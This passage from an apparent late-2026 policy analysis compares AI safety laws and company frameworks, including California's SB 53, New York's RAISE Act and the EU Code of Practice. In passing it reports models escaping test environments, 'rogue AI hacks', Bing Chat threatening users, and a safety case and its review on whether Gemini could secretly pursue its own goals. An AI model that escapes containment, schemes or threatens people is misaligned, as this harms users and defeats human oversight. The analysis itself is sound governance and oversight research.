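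When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it listed where it had fallen short of the original. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had not used basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. These lapses were minor, but the list let readers compare what the company had promised with what it did.

The most informative step would be for the company to state, for a year after a revision, what the previous version would have required for each new model, much as SecureBio runs the old and new versions of its virology test together. Anthropic could say whether Claude Mythos 5 would have crossed the abolished research threshold, and whether version 2.2 would have required a pause. It would not have to obey the old terms, but everyone could see when they would have started to constrain it.

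A developer that revises its policy should also state what would lead it to reverse the change. In February Anthropic gave an anti-regulatory political climate as one of its reasons for the revision. By the end of November its chief executive was proposing federal legislation, and the Democrats, whose House leader had called AI regulation a top priority, had won control of Congress. If Anthropic had specified which law would lead it to restore the promise to pause, legislators would know what they could gain by passing it.

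## California's SB 53 and laws meant to generate evidence

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but each company still decides what to promise in its framework. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law had been in force for about eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change.

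SB 53's requirements are deliberately light. Legislators who do not yet know which safety rules work can at least require companies to disclose what they are doing, then write stricter rules once they have seen the results. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) called SB 53 a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

### Who must comply and what they publish

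California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later training. A model initially trained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore exceeds the threshold if its developer uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. In July 2025 an Assembly committee had set this threshold at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The higher threshold exempts more start-ups from most of the law, but it also exempts a company with a very capable model and modest sales. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend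 whether to update these definitions.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, so companies that already published detailed cards had little to change.

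Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they approach ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds, applying mitigations, using third parties, protecting model weights, responding to incidents, and managing the risks of using their models internally. They must review their frameworks at least once a year.

The law sets few requirements for the quality of developers' disclosures. A later California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no specific standards for them and simply has developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. One company could publish 50 pages on its biological tests and another a single paragraph, and it is not obvious that the second would be breaking the law.

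Companies can also keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. The law penalises a large developer for failing to follow "its own frontier AI framework", so a cautious lawyer would include only the promises the company is surest it can keep. The law still has some bearing on voluntary policies, because it also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company might violate that ban by secretly ignoring its voluntary policy, but probably not by openly rewriting it.

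### What only the state sees

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Late amendments made them confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

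That change later mattered because the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened in tests and internal work, so the public would have had a particular interest in how companies assessed those risks. The public sees only the general description of a company's approach in its framework and whatever else the company volunteers.

The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send reports of critical safety incidents and reports from whistleblowers to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government. The clause that allows this does not mention the summaries on internal use, so legislators may never see them, though they would be the best source of information on unreleased models.

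From 2027 the office must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. Because there are so few large developers, the report may have to be very vague to avoid identifying them. If it listed four incidents, legislators could not tell whether four companies had one each or one company had all four, and the two cases would call for different laws. The first report will probably also omit the Hugging Face breach, which state officials said fell outside the law's definition of an incident.

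The rules on redaction are more helpful. A developer may remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If a safeguard fails in 2028, an investigator could compare what the company knew in 2026 with what it told the public.

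### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 forbids a developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but not to journalists.

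Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give each person who makes a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is a strong protection because companies can usually offer some other reason for a dismissal.

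The weakness of these whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who works on an unrelated product, for example, might notice agents leaving their test environment. California's general labour law would still protect the engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53. But it might not help if the danger was real and no law had been broken, which is roughly how officials saw the events at Hugging Face.

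Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A company at the law's revenue threshold takes in that much in less than a day. For a company with billions in revenue, the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine. The penalty section names only large developers, although smaller ones also have publishing and incident-reporting duties.

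### The California Report and the missing verification

The law's design comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill. The report calls its approach "trust but verify". It argues that developers should design their own safety practices and publish what they do, because they have most of the technical knowledge, and that others should be able to check their claims. It draws on the history of consumer products and energy, and recommends legal protection for outside evaluators as well as whistleblowers.

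Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) states that SB 53 built on the report's recommendations, and the wording of the law supports this. Several of the Legislature's findings repeat the report's principles almost word for word, with some omissions. The report lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments for transparency, but the corresponding finding in SB 53 leaves out third-party evaluations. Another of the report's principles describes transparency as part of a trust-but-verify approach, a phrase the Legislature also left out.

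SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to say how far they were involved in assessing a new model, but it does not require the developer to involve any. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

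In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that should make competent verifiers easier to find. SB 813 sets up a framework for certifying independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The laws do not appear to require developers to use these verifiers, since the state's advisers were still recommending such a requirement two months later.

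### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (10 November 2026), a study led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a year in which risks that had been hypothetical when SB 53 passed were documented. It treats the law as an experiment that could inform federal policy, and as a first step that further steps should follow.

The study's main conclusion is that California's early choices about how to carry out the law will affect what the state learns for years to come. Officials must decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort information about incidents. According to the study, the state still needs a stronger field of independent evaluators, enough reporting of serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of developing better AI.

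These are sensible priorities, but they come partly from people who helped design the approach and could be expected to see it as a good start. Singer was also a lead writer of the California Report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's three leaders, was in the study's writing group and has since joined Anthropic.

One could also judge the year more harshly, because the evidence that most alarmed policymakers did not come through SB 53. Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the summer's incidents, though California law did not require them to. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack. Outsiders cannot tell whether the state learned anything useful from the confidential summaries.

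On 18 November Newsom's office proposed going further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all developers. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, report more kinds of incident, and maintain verified ways to shut down their models. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build its successors. The office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments.

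SB 53 played only a limited part in producing the evidence for California's new proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents even though the law apparently allowed them to keep quiet, and California would have had a much weaker case if they had. The sequence still looks like the one that defenders of evidence-first policy hope for, in which a light law comes first and stricter proposals follow once there is evidence.

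### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other governments have chosen a similar design. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds signs of a consensus that developers should have to implement and publish safety frameworks, even though the US federal government has opposed state regulation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois has since enacted SB 315.

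Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but the AI Act binds them either way. Following the Code is a way to show that they comply with the Act.

| | Forecasts | Common metrics | Incident reports | Published argument for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | No; developers set their own thresholds | Yes, usually within 15 days | No; a framework and summaries of risk assessments |
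| New York, RAISE Act | No | No, though a state office can write further rules | Yes, within 72 hours | No; a framework and other risk documents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Not among its main duties | Not among its main duties | Yes | Centred on a safety framework |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, of when a developer will reach its next risk tier | Shared rules for testing, but no single set of tests or thresholds | Yes, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | A full justification goes to the AI Office; the public may get a summary |

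Only the Code requires forecasts. A signatory must divide each serious risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. Its framework must estimate when the company reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or forecasts made with other developers. The company must also explain its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

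How well these forecasts can be scored depends on the form a company chooses. If a company expects to reach the next tier in six months to three years and does so after 20 months, its forecast was right, but the range is so wide that almost any outcome would have made it right. The AI Office could score a forecast that gave a 20 percent chance of reaching the tier within a year and a 70 percent chance within two. The Code permits probabilities like these but doesn't require them. The company also defines the tier, so it could make its own forecast impossible to score by changing the definition, much as OpenAI did when it stopped rating persuasion.

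The Code also comes closest to requiring a safety case. Before a company puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a report that explains in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are useful because they give a regulator something definite to watch for. However, signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so an independent biologist would often see no more of the argument than under SB 53.

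The EU has stronger penalties than California. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

The American laws are so similar that comparing them may not teach legislators much. A company that operates in all three states is likely to write one framework for all of them, so nobody will see how it would have behaved under a different rule. New York could become an exception because its law gives rulemaking authority to a new office within the Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That office might require more detail after seeing the first frameworks, whereas California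 would generally have to pass another law to do the same.

Federal legislation could end this variety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the substance of the three state laws into federal law and then bar states from making their own, a plan OpenAI called "reverse federalism". One national rule would be simpler to follow, but adopting it now would fix in place a design that has been in force for less than a year in one state and has not yet taken effect in New York.

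### How capability thresholds became law

Capability thresholds are a good test of whether lawmakers have learned from company frameworks, because their path into SB 53 is easy to trace. Companies began using them in their policies in 2023, the Seoul commitments spread them in 2024, and in July 2025 an Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require them.

The committee's version was stricter than the final one. It would have required developers to include thresholds in their safety protocols and transparency reports, disclose when a model exceeded one, and document their response. They would also have had to say whether they could still shut a model down in a critical incident. The law Newsom signed in September requires developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds and how they apply mitigations based on the results. A summary of the results would often reveal that a model had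 crossed a threshold, but the law doesn't require developers to say so explicitly or to disclose whether they could still shut a model down.

Lawmakers cited fairly little evidence that thresholds reduce risk. The California State Assembly analysis justified the July amendments with the working group's recommendations. In the law itself, the Legislature cited the California Report and testimony at hearings, and said that major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice". It mentioned no case in which a threshold had detected a danger in time or led a company to delay a model.

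Here lawmakers required a practice because leading companies already followed it, which doesn't show that the practice works. To learn whether thresholds do what they are supposed to do, lawmakers could ask how often crossing one changed a company's decision, whether the safeguards that followed survived an outside attack, and how often a company rewrote a threshold as its models approached it. Suppose that ten models had crossed thresholds, that eight had received stronger safeguards before release, and that outside testers had failed to break the safeguards on seven of those eight. That would be real evidence that thresholds work, but not proof, because the companies might have added the safeguards anyway.

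Copying companies' existing practices was not necessarily a mistake. The Legislature's stated reason for the requirement was that some developers reported too little, and a law can fix that without anyone knowing whether thresholds prevent disasters. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do, so a company that spent money on testing is no longer at a disadvantage to one that did not. Anthropic supported the bill, while industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

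Another problem is that the Legislature found "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" necessary but passed a law that standardises very little of the content. Companies' thresholds will therefore be as hard to compare as before, and legislators will struggle to learn later what they did not know in 2025.

The timing was also unlucky, because five months after Newsom signed the law, Anthropic reported that thresholds had been much more ambiguous than it had hoped. If legislators had waited for that finding, they might have asked for something else, such as regular risk assessments whether or not a model had crossed a threshold. But they would have spent those months without a law, and Anthropic might have explained itself less fully if it had not already been under pressure to be transparent.

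### The debate over evidence-based policy

People have long disagreed about how much evidence lawmakers should have before they act. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" measures only for risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. They set four milestones: a classification of risks, research on how much AI adds to each one, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to different conditions. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that California's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science.

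Casper and colleagues reply that a high bar for evidence can prevent people from ever gathering enough to meet it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. For example, in 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn from it. If regulators act only on existing evidence, the companies they might regulate strongly influence how much evidence exists.

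Casper and colleagues also argue that a good record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, so policymakers who wait for measurements will tend to neglect those harms. Casper and colleagues therefore want early rules about process, which make developers document, test and disclose, and they propose 15 goals for such rules.

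The two camps disagree less than this suggests, because Bommasani and his co-authors apply their high standard only to committal policies. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this distinction is reasonable. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 billion. A reporting rule that costs $10 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points. A licensing system that costs $5 billion a year would have to lower it by 5 percentage points. Legislators can sensibly accept weak evidence for the reporting rule and demand strong evidence for the licensing system.

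The calculation leaves out where the evidence about those 5 points would come from. If nobody has to report incidents, legislators may never have good grounds for licensing, even if it is badly needed. This seems to be the strongest part of Casper and colleagues' argument. It supports cheap reporting rules now but does not by itself justify expensive ones.

Bommasani was later one of the two lead writers of the California Report, which moves some way towards this position. The working group counted modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. It also recommended several kinds of policy to generate more evidence. SB 53 is a compromise that both camps could largely accept, since it collects information and forbids very little.

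Casper and colleagues still disagree with the article about what should happen next. They argue that the four milestones are too vague for anyone to know when they have been met, and that an industry could use this vagueness to postpone rules indefinitely. They also criticise five of the article's authors for not disclosing ties to technology companies. A note later added to the article says that several authors had affiliations it had not listed. Readers should have known about these ties, although the ties do not refute the article's argument.

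The fourth milestone could answer much of the complaint about vagueness if legislators made it specific. For instance, they could decide in advance to make outside testing compulsory for every developer if two independent laboratory trials showed an AI model doubling novices' success rate. Karnofsky proposed that companies make commitments of this form, and governments could make them too. Without a threshold agreed in advance, opponents of a rule can always ask for another study, and supporters can treat any alarming incident as sufficient evidence.

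In late 2026 the argument was mainly about whether transparency is enough. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, concludes that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This fits the fact that several AI benchmarks stopped being useful within a couple of years. But the pace of change is a weaker objection to rules that state a goal and leave the method open. For example, a rule that monitoring must catch a certain share of staged escape attempts would not need rewriting each time the models changed.

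The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a more demanding conclusion in November, on the same day as California's proposals. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, although its AI Security Institute is among the world's leading centres for testing models. The institute depends on companies' cooperation, so it has no guarantee of access to models before release, news of incidents, or any action when its assessment differs from a company's.

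The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Some concern evidence, such as the lack of independent verification of safety claims, proof of safety before release, and compulsory incident reporting. Others concern how the government uses evidence, such as the lack of defined risk thresholds and of any power to halt a deployment. The UK has therefore had excellent testers for three years but no legal means of acting on what they find. California has made companies disclose more, without ensuring that anyone competent checks the disclosures.

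The committee also argued that government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. More evidence would not settle that question. Even if every developer agreed that a model carried a one-in-a-million annual chance of a mass-casualty attack, someone would still have to decide whether that was too high. Under SB 53, each company makes that decision for itself.

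## Which developers have adopted which proposals

By December 2026, the law required leading US developers to report some serious incidents, but publishing forecasts, using shared metrics and publishing safety cases were still voluntary. Most had done none of these three publicly.

### Adoption as of December 2026

The table covers seven US developers and DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Each mark has a test:

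- Practised: the developer has done it at least once, and there is public evidence of it.
- Promised: the developer's policy, or a pledge it signed, says that it will, but there is no public example.
- Required: a law in force obliges the developer to do it, whether or not the public sees the result.
- Not found: neither the developer's published policies nor outside reviews show any of the above. The developer may still do it privately.

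A forecast counts if someone recorded it before the result and others could score it. A metric counts as shared if the developer took part in testing that lets outsiders compare its models with a competitor's. A safety case counts if it presents an evidence-based argument that a specified system is safe enough.

| Developer | Registered forecasts | Shared metrics | Incident and near-miss reporting | Published safety cases |
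|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not found for capabilities | Practised (from 2024) | Required (from January 2026); practised beyond the law (July and October 2026) | Practised (from October 2025) |
| OpenAI | Practised once (2023); more promised | Practised (from 2024) | Required (from January 2026); practised beyond the law (July 2026) | Not found |
| Google DeepMind | Practised once, with outside forecasters (2024) | Not found, though outsiders test its models | Required (from January 2026) | Practised once (2025); internal reviews promised |
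| Meta | Not found | Not found | Required (from January 2026); practised beyond the law (2026) | Not found |
| xAI | Not found | Not found | Required (from January 2026) | Not found |
| Microsoft | Not found | Not found | Required (from January 2026) | Not found |
| Amazon | Not found | Not found | Promised for security threats (2025); required (from January 2026) | Not found |
| DeepSeek | Not found | Not found | Required under Chinese rules | Not found |

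Except on incident reporting, the entries for Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon describe the policies those companies had in December 2025. METR quoted those policies side by side, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them. The companies may have done more since.

The table is also based on the assumption that all seven US companies have trained models large enough for SB 53's reporting duty to apply. That is a safe assumption for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have published frameworks to comply with the law, but less certain for Microsoft and Amazon.

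Several of the forecasting cells required judgement. OpenAI gets credit for its GPT-4 predictions even though it revealed them only with the results, but it has not yet fulfilled its wider pledge. Anthropic has published rough confidence ratings for some of its safety goals, but these concern its own work, not its models' future capabilities. xAI's policy says it may survey employees for their projections of important developments in AI, which is too vague to count as a commitment. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI, must also give the AI Office an estimate of when they will reach the next risk tier. The table omits this requirement because signing is optional and the estimates may never be made public.

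Chinese practice as a whole appears to include more of these proposals than DeepSeek's row shows. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies pledged in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, but has not published the results. Chinese regulations require incident reporting, but they focus more on harmful content and security problems than on catastrophic risks.

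In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute reported on fifteen code-generation models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Qwen, and rated two of them high risk. The report applied the same measure to different developers' models, which is what a regulator needs. But anyone can test a model whose weights are public, so the report doesn't show that DeepSeek adopted any of the proposals. In July 2025 the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework as an example for developers. It goes further on forecasting than most Western policies, because it recommends using scaling laws to predict a model's capabilities before development starts.

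### Before and after the laws

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so California did not compel anything that companies did before then. This earlier work includes both sets of published forecasts, the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models, Anthropic's first sabotage report and Google DeepMind's one public safety case. It also includes the frameworks themselves. Companies announced more than half of them in 2025, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

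Actions since January are harder to classify as voluntary or required. Publishing a framework no longer counts as voluntary, because California's SB 53 now requires it. But the incident disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made in 2026 still count as voluntary, because the law apparently did not require them. Anthropic's Risk Reports also began after the law took effect, but they developed from the company's own earlier policy and contain much more than SB 53 requires.

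The clearest change is that Californian law now requires a transparency report with each new model. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the basic safety document that should accompany a new model, apparently breaking promises it had made to governments. Google also did not answer direct questions about whether it had given the model to US or UK government evaluators. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A developer that released a new model without a model card today would probably break the Californian law.

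Google DeepMind had improved its reporting before that duty applied. In November 2025 it published a separate report on how Gemini 3 Pro compared with its capability thresholds. It explained that it had based its weapons scenarios on public literature, case studies and expert surveys, and acknowledged that its estimates of the harm were highly uncertain. The law may therefore have required a practice that Google DeepMind had already resumed.

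### Google DeepMind's safety case reviews

In February 2025, well before SB 53, Google DeepMind (2025) promised to write a safety case for any model that reached a critical capability level, and to make the model generally available only if a governance body approved the case. In September, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company conducts safety case reviews before external launches when a model reaches a relevant level. The company also extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

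Under Google's current framework, from April 2026, staff first develop and test safeguards. They then assess the remaining risk, and add a safety case if the model has reached a critical level. A governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release. Low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, can go ahead without a full capability assessment if that body agrees.

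None of this commits Google to publishing a safety case. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to tell the appropriate government authorities, subject to considerations about proprietary information. Outsiders also cannot easily tell who carries out the reviews. The February 2025 framework named three internal councils, but Stelling and colleagues found that the September version referred only to an "appropriate governance function", as does the current one. In a separate document, Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, and this forum may also carry out the reviews.

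The lack of published reviews therefore has at least two possible explanations. Google DeepMind may have reviewed safety cases privately, or its models may not have reached the levels that require a safety case. For instance, it judged Gemini 3 Pro below its weapons threshold. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case can document that a developer followed its own framework for a particular system. Even a redacted safety case would show whether a review had taken place.

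Google DeepMind earns its "practised" mark for a different document, a 2025 safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, according to tests on simpler tasks.

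If both steps are right, the conclusion follows. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues spent about four person-months checking the steps, with very little help from DeepMind. They praised the clear structure but disputed the first step, because people have caused great damage without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent millions of orders in 45 minutes.

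The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own standard, which included losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both incidents were accidents, whereas the safety case concerns deliberate misbehaviour. But they show that a single change can get past ordinary oversight and do enormous damage, and a misaligned model might need only one such opportunity.

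Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. That is why the table's entry is "practised once". A regulator would learn much more from a safety case used in the release decision, because the company's executives would have had something to lose if the argument was wrong.

More recent documents come closer to a full argument. Google DeepMind refers readers to its safety reports for evaluation results and mitigation plans. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) runs to more than 90 pages and includes an assessment of loss-of-control risks, with its own scope and a section on key assumptions. It also reports that AI is automating some parts of AI research, with humans still involved, but is not significantly accelerating the whole process. Under a more generous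 test, the report might count as a safety case, much as Anthropic's Risk Reports do in the table, although they don't fully meet the definition either.

### What the outside assessments measured

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' written frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention and 100 percent on one it meets to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score better than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers gave the first scores and two others checked them for consistency.

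The other numerical study covers an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 on matters such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looks for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two people answered every question separately and agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

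| Developer | Framework score | Framework's promise to disclose risks | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 83.3% |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Google DeepMind (Google for the last column) | 20% | 25% | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 18% | 50% | 66.7% |
| xAI | 16% | 75% | Did not sign |

The median framework scored 18 percent, and the average company met 53 percent of the White House indicators. The first study used a deliberately demanding standard and the second gave credit for minimal steps, so the difference doesn't mean that companies do far more than they write down.

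A low framework score also does not show that better promises are impossible. Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling" from the highest score any company received on each criterion. For example, if one company scored 80 percent on audits and 0 on thresholds, and another scored 0 on audits and 60 percent on thresholds, they would average 40 and 30 percent. A company that matched the higher score on each criterion would average 70 percent. The actual ceiling was 54 percent, three times the median. For governance, the ceiling was 75 percent and the median was 20 percent.

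Neither study directly tests how safely a company behaves, and a company's score for its policy may not match its conduct. xAI got 75 percent for its promise to disclose risks in the same year that it released Grok 4 without a model card. Google DeepMind got only 25 percent for the same promise, but has since published some of the industry's more detailed safety reports. The scores also go out of date quickly, and Anthropic's are for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent.

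The White House study comes closer to measuring conduct, but a company that did the work without disclosing it would score zero. This matters most for the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure matches its scores for individual companies.) Some companies may have had good security that they did not want to describe to attackers. The average for watermarking, 92 percent, was inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks.

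Eight companies appear in both studies, and they rank in a similar order, with a correlation of about 0.86. Both studies give higher scores to companies that publish a lot, which could produce the same correlation even if none of the companies followed its policy very well. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that companies with better policies also keep their promises better.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, reviews other people's research and does not score companies. The November 2025 update noted that thresholds are often implicit, so outsiders must infer them from what a company does, such as restricting access to a model. Bengio and colleagues found that standardised outside audits are missing, so the gap between companies' policies and their conduct remains mostly unmeasured, and the adoption table does not measure it either.

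### Why adoption is uneven

Cost could explain only some of the empty cells. Laboratory trials and safety cases are expensive. Anthropic's Risk Reports are long, and Barrett and colleagues needed months just to review one much narrower argument. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could easily afford such work. Google DeepMind already pays for long safety reports and says it writes safety cases, so publishing those cases would add little expense beyond redacting them.

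The effort a proposal takes explains adoption least well in the forecasting column, where only two companies have a mark, each for a single exercise. Developers need probability estimates anyway to plan their safeguards, and publishing one takes a few minutes once staff have worked it out, so this column would be one of the fullest if companies adopted the easiest proposals first. The framework scores follow a similar pattern, with the widest gap between common and best practice in governance, where companies could copy risk committees and internal audits from banks or airlines.

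Commercial secrecy is a much better explanation in the case of forecasts, because competitors can learn from a forecast how good the next model may be. It is also consistent with OpenAI revealing its GPT-4 predictions only after the model was finished, and with Google's caveat about proprietary information. In the White House study, all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps to sell the models, but OpenAI, the top scorer, did not get credit for reporting its models' limitations.

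But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, since a company can keep a forecast from its competitors by giving it only to a government. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, with a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the US government. Secrecy also doesn't explain the shared metrics column well, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly yet let each other test their models with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic has also published a long safety argument with the sensitive parts blacked out, so secrecy is a better reason for redactions than for publishing nothing.

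Legal exposure would lead companies to avoid precise statements that could later be used against them. If a company forecast a 30 percent chance that its next model would help novices make weapons, then released it without strong safeguards, the forecast could become important evidence in a lawsuit. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may create liability. Many frameworks are also vague where a precise promise would be easiest to enforce. None of the twelve, for example, sets a substantial measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

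Two companies' revisions partly test this explanation. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework. It had committed to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, and now said only that it might. In September, Google DeepMind changed a promise to update its safety cases to a statement that it may do so if necessary. Neither company could yet be fined under SB 53, so the penalties did not cause these changes. Their lawyers may have anticipated the law, which was already moving through the Legislature. But neither company published a clear justification, and a general reluctance to make firm commitments would explain the changes equally well.

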